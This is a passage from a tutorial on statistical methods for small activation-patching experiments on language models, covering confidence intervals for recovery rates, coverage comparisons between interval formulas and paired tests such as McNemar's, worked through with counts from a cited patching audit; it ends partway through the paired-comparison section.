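# Statistics for small activation-patching studies: intervals, paired comparisons and repeated seeds with 20 to 100 problems

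## What does a patching experiment on a few dozen problems measure?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs a model on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. The researcher then runs the model on a second input, replaces the activations at one place with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks compute their answers. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) still calls it a central tool of that field.

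The idea came from causal inference. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) adapted it to language models by treating neurons and other components as intermediate steps through which an input affects an output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used an early form of patching, causal tracing, to look for where a model recalls facts.

### One problem, step by step

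Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys four boxes and gives away nine pencils. How many does she have left? The right answer to this word problem is 39. A patching experiment on it needs three runs of the model, in the order given in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), and then a score.

1. Clean run. The researcher gives the model the plain problem. It answers 39, and the researcher saves its activations.
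2. Corrupted run. The same problem goes in with an altered prompt, and the model now gives a wrong answer, say 48.
3. Patched run. The altered prompt goes in again, but at one patch site (a layer, and one or more token positions, a token being a word or piece of a word) the researcher replaces the activation with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream of the site computes as usual from the new value.
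4. Scoring. A program reads off the final number. If it is 39, the patch has succeeded on this problem. Any other result is a failure, including a new wrong answer.

A success shows that the inserted activation was enough to restore the answer, but not that it was necessary. To test necessity, a researcher copies the activation in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can give very different results.

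As controls, a researcher can also insert random noise, zeros, or another layer's activation at the same site, instead of the activation from the clean run.

For problem number i, the recovery indicator R_i is 1 if the patched run gives the right answer and 0 if it does not. The recovery rate on n problems is the average of the indicators:

p̂ = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

If a patch restores the right answer on 10 problems out of 22, the recovery rate is 45.5%.

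### Yes-or-no scores and continuous scores

Many patching studies use a finer measure, the gap between two tokens' logits. Logits are the raw scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary at each step, before converting them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and a gap of d makes one token e^d times as probable as the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average gap of about 3.5 between the right and the wrong name on a sentence-completion task, which means odds of about 33 to 1.

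Write LD for the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by the share of this difference that it restores:

restored share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means full restoration. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula with the probability of the right answer in place of LD.

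Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that moves it to −0.2 restores 36% of the gap, and the model still prefers the wrong answer. A patch that moves it to +0.2 restores 44%, and the model switches to the right one. A yes-or-no score would count the first patch as a failure and the second as a success, even though their effects are similar. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring a model, where many components each contribute a little, and accept accuracy for confirming a hypothesis. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score.

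The yes-or-no score is practical for arithmetic that a model works out in text, because the final number may come hundreds of tokens after the patch, and no single pair of logits at the patched position stands for "right" and "wrong". However, each run takes a lot of compute and yields only one bit of information.

### The running example

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) reports enough counts to serve as a worked example. The study uses two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its problems come mainly from GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The corrupted prompts wrap these problems in text that makes a model answer wrongly, and the two kinds of wrapper that matter here are labelled "puzzle" and "few-shot". Decoding is greedy, so the model always takes its most probable next token and writes its answers without random sampling.

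Tai asks whether a patch succeeds because of the content of the clean activation or whether almost any replacement at that site would work. Tai first runs a sweep with only the clean source, using 30 qualifying problems for most pairings of model and wrapper and 19 for one. The sweep covers every second layer plus the last, and five patch lengths, from the first generated token alone to the first 16. Tai then fixes the patch site and audits it by testing every source on the same problems: the clean run, random noise with a matched spread, zeros, and a clean activation from a different layer. For the puzzle wrapper, the audit uses problems that were not in the sweep. This avoids the overestimate that comes from choosing a layer and measuring its effect on the same data.

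The audits gave these recovery rates.

| Model and wrapper | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Cross-layer | Seeds for random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 100 | 45% | 40–45% | 31% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% | 1 |
| Llama3-8B, few-shot | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 22 | 45.5% | 36.4–50.0% | 40.9% | 13.6% | 3 |

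On the Qwen puzzle problems, patching in noise did as well as patching in the clean activation. A reader who saw only the 40% result for the clean activation might have concluded that the patch restored the right computation.

Tai also reports separate reruns of the clean patch at the frozen site, again on 100 problems each. The reruns produced 47 recoveries for Qwen with the puzzle wrapper and 39 for Llama3, compared with 40 and 45 in the audits. Tai does not make clear how many problems the reruns and audits share, so we cannot confidently attribute these gaps of seven and six points to the draw of problems. Because of the gaps, anyone quoting a rate needs to say which cohort it comes from.

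### Why so few problems qualify

Compute is one limit on the number of problems. With 30 problems, 15 layers and five patch lengths, the Qwen sweep for a single wrapper takes 2,250 patched runs, each of which can produce a full worked solution. The causal-tracing experiments of 2022 could average results over 1,000 prompts, with ten draws of noise for each, partly because they needed only the model's prediction for the next few letters of a fact.

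The number of qualifying problems is the tighter limit. A problem can show recovery only if the model gets it right in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run, because patching needs a lost correct answer to restore. For Qwen with the puzzle wrapper, Tai scanned 236 problems. The model answered 187 correctly without the wrapper and got 100 of those wrong with it, so 42% of the scanned problems qualified. For Llama3, Tai scanned 404 problems. The model answered 303 correctly without the wrapper and got 100 of those wrong with it, so 25% qualified. On a second benchmark, MATH-500, 50 of the 500 scanned problems qualified.

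The share of usable pairs can be far lower. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, patched models that read images of item cards and pick a combination satisfying several constraints. Their corrupted input makes one unsuitable item look attractive. With eight items on display, they tried 100 pairs of inputs on the model Gemma-3-4B. It failed both versions of 88 pairs, solved both versions of five, and solved only the corrupted version of one. That left six usable pairs, in which it solved only the uncorrupted version. To collect 100 pairs for a smaller Qwen model at the same difficulty, they built banks of 4,800 pairs, of which 118 were eligible.

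In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) used sets of 50 to 100 pairs to patch models that fail arithmetic problems containing typos and similar errors. They also measured a ceiling on recovery by patching every layer at once. The ceiling was 100% for one model but only 60% for another, and they treated results from any model with a ceiling below 80% as exploratory. A 50% recovery rate at one layer is half the ceiling for the first model but five-sixths of it for the second.

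### Which problems the rate describes

The recovery rate covers only the problems that qualified for the experiment. Tai's 47% is an estimate for problems like those in GSM8K that this copy of Qwen answers correctly when asked plainly and wrongly under this wrapper, not for arithmetic problems in general. Since 42% of scanned problems qualified, the recovered problems make up about 20% of all those scanned. For Llama3, the same calculation gives about 10%.

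Different problems also qualify for each model. Llama3 resisted the puzzle wrapper on two thirds of the problems it could solve, and Qwen did so on just under half. The Llama3 cohort is therefore more selected, and a difference between the two models' recovery rates reflects differences in the problems as well as in the patch. Dai and colleagues make the same point about their own cohorts, which range from 6 to 100 pairs.

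Qualification admits only problems that the model gets wrong without a patch, so the unpatched recovery rate is zero and any disturbance can only leave it there or raise it. If noise corrects the model's answer on 42 of 100 problems, the recovery rate is 42%, and any harm the same noise might do to problems the model still gets right under the wrapper is not counted. A recovery rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate from a control source, since we learn little about the clean activation by comparing zero with 40%.

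### Samples, intervals and error rates

The 100 problems in an audit are a sample from the population of qualifying problems. The recovery rate on the sample estimates the true rate, which is the rate the same patch would have over the whole population. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that patching results in general should be treated as estimates. They computed exact patching effects one input at a time and found that the effect of a single component varied widely between inputs from the same distribution. An average over a few dozen inputs therefore depends on which inputs were sampled.

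A confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For 47 recoveries out of 100, Tai reports a 95% interval from 37.5% to 56.7%, using the Wilson method, one of several ways to build an interval for a proportion. If many researchers each drew a fresh sample of qualifying problems and built an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. This long-run share is called the coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage applies to the long sequence of intervals and not to any one of them, because a single interval, such as 37.5% to 56.7%, either contains the true rate or does not.

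A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if a particular hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a patch recovers 15 problems out of 20 and the hypothesis is a true rate of 50%. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time. Including the equally extreme results of 5 or fewer heads doubles this, so the two-sided p-value is 0.041.

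A Type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis, for example by reporting a difference between two sources that have the same true rate. Researchers limit how often this happens in the long run by fixing a p-value threshold in advance, usually 0.05. Tai allows an error probability of 0.05 in choosing the site and 0.15 in the audit, so the whole procedure can give a wrong label up to one time in five, which is a looser standard than the intervals marked "95%" might suggest.

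People who use these terms professionally often misunderstand them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found persistent errors in every group. Many participants mistook a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

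### What could have come out differently

An interval describes how far a result might move if part of the study were repeated, so its meaning depends on which part. At least three parts of a patching study could have come out differently.

The most obvious source of variation is the choice of problems. Another 100 qualifying problems would give another count, and the interval around 47 out of 100 covers only this variation. It also assumes that the problems behave like a random draw from the population. Taking problems in benchmark order meets that assumption only if the order is unrelated to how well the patch works.

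Some interventions are themselves random. A random source is noise drawn with a particular seed, so changing the seed changes the noise. Tai tried three seeds on the same 22 Qwen few-shot problems with the same model, and recovery ranged from 36.4% (8 problems) to 50.0% (11 problems). The clean and zero sources involve no random draw, so repeating the experiment under greedy decoding should give the same answers.

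Training is the third source of variation. It starts from random weights and takes its data in a partly random order, so training the same design again would produce a different network, and patching might work at a different layer. Each of Tai's models is a single trained network. Dai and colleagues state that the intervals on their benchmark scores leave out variation between training runs, and adding more problems would not make the intervals include it.

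## How precise is a recovery rate from 20 to 100 problems?

In Tai's audit of Qwen with the few-shot wrapper, the clean patch restored the right answer on 10 of 22 problems, a recovery rate of 45.5%. Another 22 qualifying problems could easily have given 8 or 13 recoveries. Several formulas give a confidence interval for such a rate, and the choice of formula matters with so few problems.

### The textbook interval

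If a patch has true recovery rate p and the problems are independent, the sample rate on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly its typical distance from p. In large samples the rate lands within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval, therefore goes 1.96 standard errors to each side of the sample rate. Nobody knows p, so the formula uses the sample rate p̂ in its place:

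p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 10 recoveries in 22 problems the standard error is 10.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 24.6% to 66.3%.

That looks reasonable, but the formula fails for other counts from the same audit. When Tai inserted a clean activation from a different layer, the model recovered on 3 of the 22 problems. The Wald interval for this rate starts at −0.7%, which is impossible. If a patch fails on all 22 problems, p̂ and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. Taken literally, this would mean that 22 failures are enough to prove the patch never works. The interval also has no width when a patch succeeds every time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some models' Wald intervals extended outside the possible range and others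 had zero width.

The formula's 95% intervals also often contain the true rate less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall is erratic. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage for many combinations of n and p. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 problems and 90.4% with 18.

Coverage jumps because recoveries come in whole numbers, and changing the number of problems can add or remove a count whose interval contains the true rate. For example, if the true rate is 50%, the Wald interval for five recoveries out of 17 contains it, reaching up to 51.1%, but the interval for five out of 18 stops at 48.5% and misses it. The intervals that contain 50% are those for 5 to 12 recoveries with 17 problems and 6 to 12 with 18.

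A larger sample does not guarantee accurate coverage. Brown and colleagues found that the Wald interval has 91.9% coverage with 40 problems and a true rate of 50%. With 100 problems, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. The 40-problem case meets both thresholds, since both products are 20. The rule is also impossible to check in practice because p is unknown.

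### The Wilson interval

The Wald formula's problems start with estimating the standard error from the sample rate. In 1927, Edwin Wilson published a method that avoids this by testing every candidate for the true rate. For a candidate p₀, the standard error is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), which doesn't have to be estimated. The candidate passes if the sample rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p₀. This is called a score test, and the Wilson interval contains every candidate that passes it.

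To find the two ends, write x for the number of recoveries and z for 1.96. At each end, the distance between sample rate and candidate is exactly z standard errors:

(p̂ − p₀)² = z² × p₀(1 − p₀)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in p₀:

(n + z²)p₀² − (2x + z²)p₀ + x²/n = 0

Its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

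For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84, z²/2 is 1.92 and z²/4 is 0.96. With 10 recoveries in 22 problems, the calculation goes as follows.

- Centre: (10 + 1.92)/(22 + 3.84) = 0.461
- Half-width: 1.96 × √(10 × 12/22 + 0.96)/25.84 = 0.192
- Interval: 26.9% to 65.3%

We can check the limits against the test. If the true rate were 26.9%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and the observed 45.5% would be 18.5 points, or 1.96 standard errors, above the true rate. If the true rate were 65.3%, the standard error would be 10.1 points, and the observed rate would be 19.9 points, or 1.96 standard errors, below it.

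Tai also tested a patch site chosen on GSM8K on a second benchmark, MATH-500, without retuning. The patch recovered 13 of 50 problems. The interval's centre is 14.92/53.84, or 0.277, and its half-width is 1.96 × √(13 × 37/50 + 0.96)/53.84, or 0.118, so it runs from 15.9% to 39.6%.

### No recoveries at all

With no recoveries, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 0 out of 22, the upper limit is 3.84/25.84, so the interval runs from 0 to 14.9%. A patch that failed on all 22 problems could still have a true recovery rate of one in seven. Even with 100 failures in 100 problems, the upper limit is 3.7%.

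Tai reports a count of 0 out of 22, without an interval, for the condition with no patch. This count is zero because of how Tai selected the problems, so it has no sampling error and needs no interval. The range from 0 to 14.9% applies to an intervention that could have succeeded on those 22 problems but never did.

### The pull toward one half

The centre of the Wilson interval is not the sample rate. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write it as a weighted average of the sample rate and one half:

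centre = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²)

One half gets 15% of the weight with 22 problems and under 4% with 100. For 10 out of 22, the centre moves only from 45.5% to 46.1%, because the observed rate is already close to one half. For the cross-layer result of 3 out of 22, the centre moves from 13.6% to 19.0%.

The interval extends further toward 50% because the standard error depends on the true rate. It is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0 and 100%. A true rate of 33% would produce widely scattered results, so 3 recoveries in 22 are still compatible with it. The test rejects a true rate of 4%, because results would then fall close to 4%. The interval for 3 out of 22 therefore runs from 4.7% to 33.3%, reaching 9 points below the sample rate and 20 points above it. The best single estimate is still the sample rate, 13.6%. A report should give that rate with the two limits, rather than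 "19% ± 14" or "13.6% ± 14".

### How wide the interval is

At a sample rate of 50%, the half-width of the Wilson interval simplifies to 0.98/√(n + 3.84). The table lists the half-widths at sample rates of 50% and 10% for four sample sizes.

| Problems | Half-width at 50% | Interval at 50% | Half-width at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.1 points | 29.9–70.1% | 13.7 points |
| 30 | 16.8 points | 33.2–66.8% | 11.1 points |
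| 50 | 13.4 points | 36.6–63.4% | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 40.4–59.6% | 6.0 points |

With 20 problems, it is hard to tell a patch that works half the time from one that works a third or two thirds of the time. With 100 problems, the uncertainty is still about ten percentage points either way. Tai reports two rates for the clean patch on Qwen's puzzle problems, 40% in the audit and 47% in the rerun, and each lies inside the other's interval.

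Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many problems. Estimating a 50% recovery rate to within five percentage points takes 381 qualifying problems. At the qualification rates in Tai's puzzle cohorts, finding that many means scanning about 900 problems for Qwen and more than 1,500 for Llama3.

Tai's MATH-500 test shows how slowly the interval narrows on real data. Tai reports 10 recoveries in 30 problems, 12 in 40 and 13 in 50. The width of the interval falls from 32 percentage points to 27 and then 24. The recovery rate drifts from 33% to 26%, which is still well inside the first interval of 19.2% to 51.2%.

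These widths apply to a single recovery rate. Comparing two patches on the same problems requires an interval for the paired difference. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute.

### Other formulas on the same counts

Four other intervals appear often enough in the literature that a reader of patching studies may meet them.

The Agresti–Coull interval keeps Wilson's centre and applies the simple Wald formula around it, with a larger sample size. At the 95% level, the formula uses n + 3.84 in place of n, which is nearly the same as adding two successes and two failures to the data, so 10 out of 22 becomes 12 out of 26.

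Many textbooks call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly rather than a normal approximation. For 10 recoveries in 22, its lower limit is the true rate at which 10 or more recoveries would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit is the true rate at which 10 or fewer would have that probability.

The other two are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true rate is before the data are seen, and updates it with the observed counts. The interval holds the middle 95% of the updated probability. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible, and the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The Jeffreys prior gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and the updated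 distribution is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). By convention, the Jeffreys interval also has a lower limit of exactly zero when there are no successes.

The table applies all six methods to the same counts.

| Method | 10 of 22 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 24.6–66.3% | 13.8–38.2% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 26.9–65.3% | 15.9–39.6% | 0–14.9% |
| Agresti–Coull | 26.9–65.4% | 15.8–39.7% | 0–17.5% |
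| Jeffreys | 26.3–65.7% | 15.4–39.3% | 0–10.7% |
| Uniform prior | 26.8–65.5% | 15.9–39.6% | 0.1–14.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 24.4–67.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 0–15.4% |

For the two intermediate counts, the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and two Bayesian intervals agree to within about half a percentage point. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, and for 10 out of 22 its total width is five percentage points greater. Switching between these methods would not change any sensible interpretation of Tai's results.

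The intervals differ more when the count is zero. The Agresti–Coull interval has the highest upper limit, and its formula gives a lower limit below zero, shown as zero in the table. The Jeffreys interval has the lowest upper limit, 10.7%, which Brown and colleagues consider too low. They found that the interval's coverage drops sharply for true rates very close to 0 or 100%, and traced the drop to this limit. Their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead, which is 15.4% for 22 problems.

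### Which one to use

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they find that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform about equally well, and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to explain. They advise against using the Wald interval at all. In a comment on the paper, Agresti and Coull endorse these recommendations overall, but prefer Wilson for statistical practice at any sample size and their own interval for teaching. Since patching studies fall on both sides of 40 problems and software does the arithmetic, using Wilson throughout is simpler than switching formulas at 40.

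The main disagreement in the published discussion was about what "95%" should mean. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate, while the Wilson interval's coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below. At a true rate of 50%, for example, the Wilson interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 problems and 96.9% with 18.

Agresti and Coull compared the methods by their average coverage, treating all true rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. These are their results for nominal 95% intervals.

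| Problems | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Average coverage can hide bad cases, so it also matters how often coverage stays close to its target. With 20 problems, the Wilson interval's coverage is between 93% and 97% for 79% of possible true rates. For Clopper–Pearson the share is 30%, because its coverage is usually above 97%.

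The Wilson interval can contain the true rate too rarely when that rate is near 0 or 100%. With 22 problems, a single recovery gives an interval that starts at 0.8%. If the true rate is just below 0.8%, the interval contains it only when the patch never succeeds, which happens about 84% of the time. Larger samples move the low coverage closer to 0 and 100% but do not remove it. With 100 problems, the minimum coverage is still 83.8%, at a true rate of 0.2%. But Agresti and Coull found coverage below 90% for only 1% of possible true rates with 20 problems, and for 0.2% with 100.

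George Casella, who commented on Brown and colleagues, was uncomfortable with any interval that misses its stated level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also argued that too much coverage is better than too little, but pointed out that Clopper–Pearson is wider than a guarantee requires. A computer can search for shorter intervals whose coverage never falls below 95%, and one such method, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, was already available in commercial software. In Corcoran and Mehta's comparison with 25 observations, it was at most 2.5 points longer on average than the Jeffreys interval.

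Brown and colleagues replied that these guaranteed intervals can be 8 to 10% longer than theirs, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the coverage calculated from them is approximate too, and "95%" should mean close to 95%.

Their second argument is strong for patching studies. The guarantee holds only if the problems are independent draws with the same chance of success, and benchmark problems taken in file order meet that condition roughly at best. When the goal is to describe a recovery rate, it makes little sense to accept a wider interval for a strict guarantee that rests on a rough assumption. The case for Clopper–Pearson is better when a researcher wants to rule something out. If a study claims that a patch restores the answer on at most 15% of problems, and being wrong would have serious consequences,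 a more cautious limit justifies a few extra points of width. After 22 failures in 22 problems, the Wilson interval would barely support that claim, and the Clopper–Pearson interval would not.

### Tests on simulated benchmarks

Brown and colleagues and Agresti and Coull worked out coverage mathematically. Two more recent studies used simulation, with AI evaluation in mind.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 artificial benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. On every benchmark they computed intervals by several methods, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate (the coverage). They repeated the procedure five times with different seeds, and the coverage barely changed.

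The Wald intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated level at every size. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% in Agresti and Coull's calculation. About one interval in 13 therefore missed the true rate, instead of the expected one in 20. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated levels at all four sizes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and both take a line or two of code in SciPy.

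This test somewhat favored the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew its true rates from the uniform distribution that is the interval's prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran it with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the number of questions grew.

The bootstrap also fell short in their main simulation. This general method draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recomputes the rate for each, and takes the interval from the spread of those rates. For a single rate, it shares the Wald formula's weakness of using the observed rate in place of the true one. If all 22 results are failures, every new sample also contains 22 failures, so the interval for a zero count has no width.

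André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, were less critical of the bootstrap. They used real outputs from 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks, which gave 228 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 10 images upward, and checked how often the intervals for accuracy contained the true value.

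With 10 images, the median coverage of the Wilson interval was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, the simplest kind, and 88% for a bias-corrected one. The Wilson intervals were no wider. Wilson remained statistically better at every sample size, but André and colleagues consider the difference meaningful only below 25 images. By 50, a typical user would hardly notice it. The Wald interval did poorly in this study too, and the Clopper–Pearson interval had higher coverage than needed.

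The two studies probably differ on the bootstrap because they included different success rates. Bowyer and colleagues gave equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%, including the extremes, where the bootstrap and the Wald interval do worst. André and colleagues used whatever accuracies the trained models had and summarised them by the median, which doesn't show the worst cases. With 50 test images, the percentile bootstrap for accuracy failed severely only on datasets in which some classes were much more common than others.

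Most of the recovery rates in Tai's audits are between 20% and 70%, where the methods give the most similar intervals. For the rerun with 47 recoveries in 100 problems, the Wald interval is 37.2% to 56.8%, and the Wilson interval is almost identical at 37.5% to 56.7%. So a published Wald interval for a mid-range rate on 100 problems is no reason to distrust a study. The choice of formula matters more for samples of 20 or 30 problems, and for control patches that almost never succeed.

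### What the Wilson interval assumes

The Wilson formula takes only two numbers, the recoveries and the problems, so it cannot correct for anything about how a study produced them.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent. Suppose a benchmark contains 50 arithmetic problems, each in two nearly identical wordings, and a patch always has the same result on both. The study has 100 rows but only as much information as 50 problems. At a recovery rate of 50%, the formula would give a half-width of 9.6 points instead of the correct 13.4. Counting runs of the same problem with different seeds as separate problems causes the same kind of error.

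Bowyer and colleagues simulated a less extreme version, based on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Each group of questions had its own success rate, which varied around the overall rate. Methods that ignored the groups, including Wilson, missed their stated coverage. A standard correction to the Wald formula for grouped data also fell short in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept the right coverage throughout. Patching problems generated from a few templates are grouped in a similar way, and the small number of templates is a warning that they may provide less information than the same number of independent problems.

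All of Tai's problems within a cohort share the same wrapper text, so the interval applies only to that wrapper. The shared text does not make the results on separate problems dependent.

The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed the patch site before seeing results on these problems. If the researcher used the same problems to choose which layer to report, the Wilson interval will be too high. Tai fixed the site for the 47 out of 100 and the 13 out of 50 beforehand, using other problems. For the 10 out of 22, Tai does not state that the few-shot sweep and audit used different problems. If they overlap, 45.5% may overestimate the true rate, and the interval from 26.9% to 65.3% does not account for this.

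## How should two patches tried on the same problems be compared?

Tai's clean patch recovered 10 of 22 Qwen few-shot problems, and the cross-layer patch recovered 3 of the same 22, so each problem has a pair of results. The comparison also depends on how many problems both patches recovered, which the two totals don't show.

### The table of paired outcomes

Each problem falls into one of four groups, and the letters stand for the number of problems in each.

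| | Cross-layer patch succeeds | Cross-layer patch fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean patch succeeds | a | b | a + b |
| Clean patch fails | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The paired difference is the clean patch's recovery rate minus the cross-layer patch's:

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

The difference in recovery rates is (b − c)/n, so it depends on the discordant pairs, the b + c problems on which one patch succeeds and the other fails. Problems that both patches recover, or that neither recovers, affect it only through n, the total number of problems. In Tai's audit, b − c is 7 and n is 22, so the difference is 7/22, or 31.8 percentage points. With the same b − c in a study of 100 problems, the difference would be 7 points.

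### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The Wilson intervals for the two patches, 26.9% to 65.3% and 4.7% to 33.3%, overlap. For two reasons, this doesn't show that the patches could easily have the same true rate.

Even with two separate sets of problems, checking whether the intervals overlap requires too large a gap between the rates. The standard errors of the two rates are 10.6 and 7.3 points, so two simple Wald intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × (10.6 + 7.3), or 35.1 points. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(10.6² + 7.3²), or 12.9 points. A gap of 1.96 × 12.9, or 25.3 points, would be enough.

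The check also ignores the pairing. Some problems may be easy to recover with almost any patch, and a sample with many of them raises both rates together. This shared luck drops out of the difference. The standard error of a paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the clean patch won all seven discordant pairs, this is 9.9 points, and a gap of 19.5 points would be enough.

Pairing helps more when the two patches tend to succeed on the same problems. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, looked at 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same benchmark questions. Good models tend to solve the same questions, so a sample-size formula for separate samples gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

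Two patches with similar recovery rates may recover largely different problems. On the Qwen puzzle problems, Tai reports 40% recovery for the clean activation and 42% for noise, with an interval for the difference from −15 to +11 points. Tai prints only the totals, but the width of the interval implies about 44 discordant pairs, meaning problems that only one patch recovered. By this estimate, the clean patch alone recovered about 21 problems, noise alone about 23, and both patches about 19. If the patches' successes were independent, we would expect about 17 shared recoveries. These estimates suggest that the two patches recovered largely different problems, which a test for a difference in rates cannot detect.

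### A coin-flip test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It tests the hypothesis that the two patches have the same true recovery rate. Each rate is the chance that both patches succeed plus the chance that only that patch does. The first part is the same for both, so if the rates are equal, a discordant pair, in which only one patch succeeds, is equally likely to be a success for the clean patch or the cross-layer patch, like the toss of a fair coin.

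With m discordant pairs, the number won by the clean patch has the distribution of heads in m tosses:

P(b = k) = C(m, k) / 2^m

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m pairs. The exact p-value is the total probability of the loser's count and all smaller counts, doubled to cover both directions. If the two patches win equally often, the p-value is 1. For a split of 8 to 1, it is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same distribution for experiments on matched pairs.

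The exact two-sided p-value is smallest when one patch wins all m discordant pairs, which gives p = 2/2^m. This is 0.0625 for five discordant pairs and 0.031 for six, so a study with fewer than six discordant pairs cannot get a p-value below 0.05, however many problems it includes.

The required majority becomes less extreme as discordant pairs accumulate. The table shows the closest split that still gives an exact p-value below 0.05.

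| Discordant pairs | Closest split below 0.05 | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.043 |

### What 10 and 3 out of 22 allow

The totals in Tai's audit fit four different tables.

| Both succeed | Only clean | Only cross-layer | Neither | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0.016 |
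| 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 0.092 |

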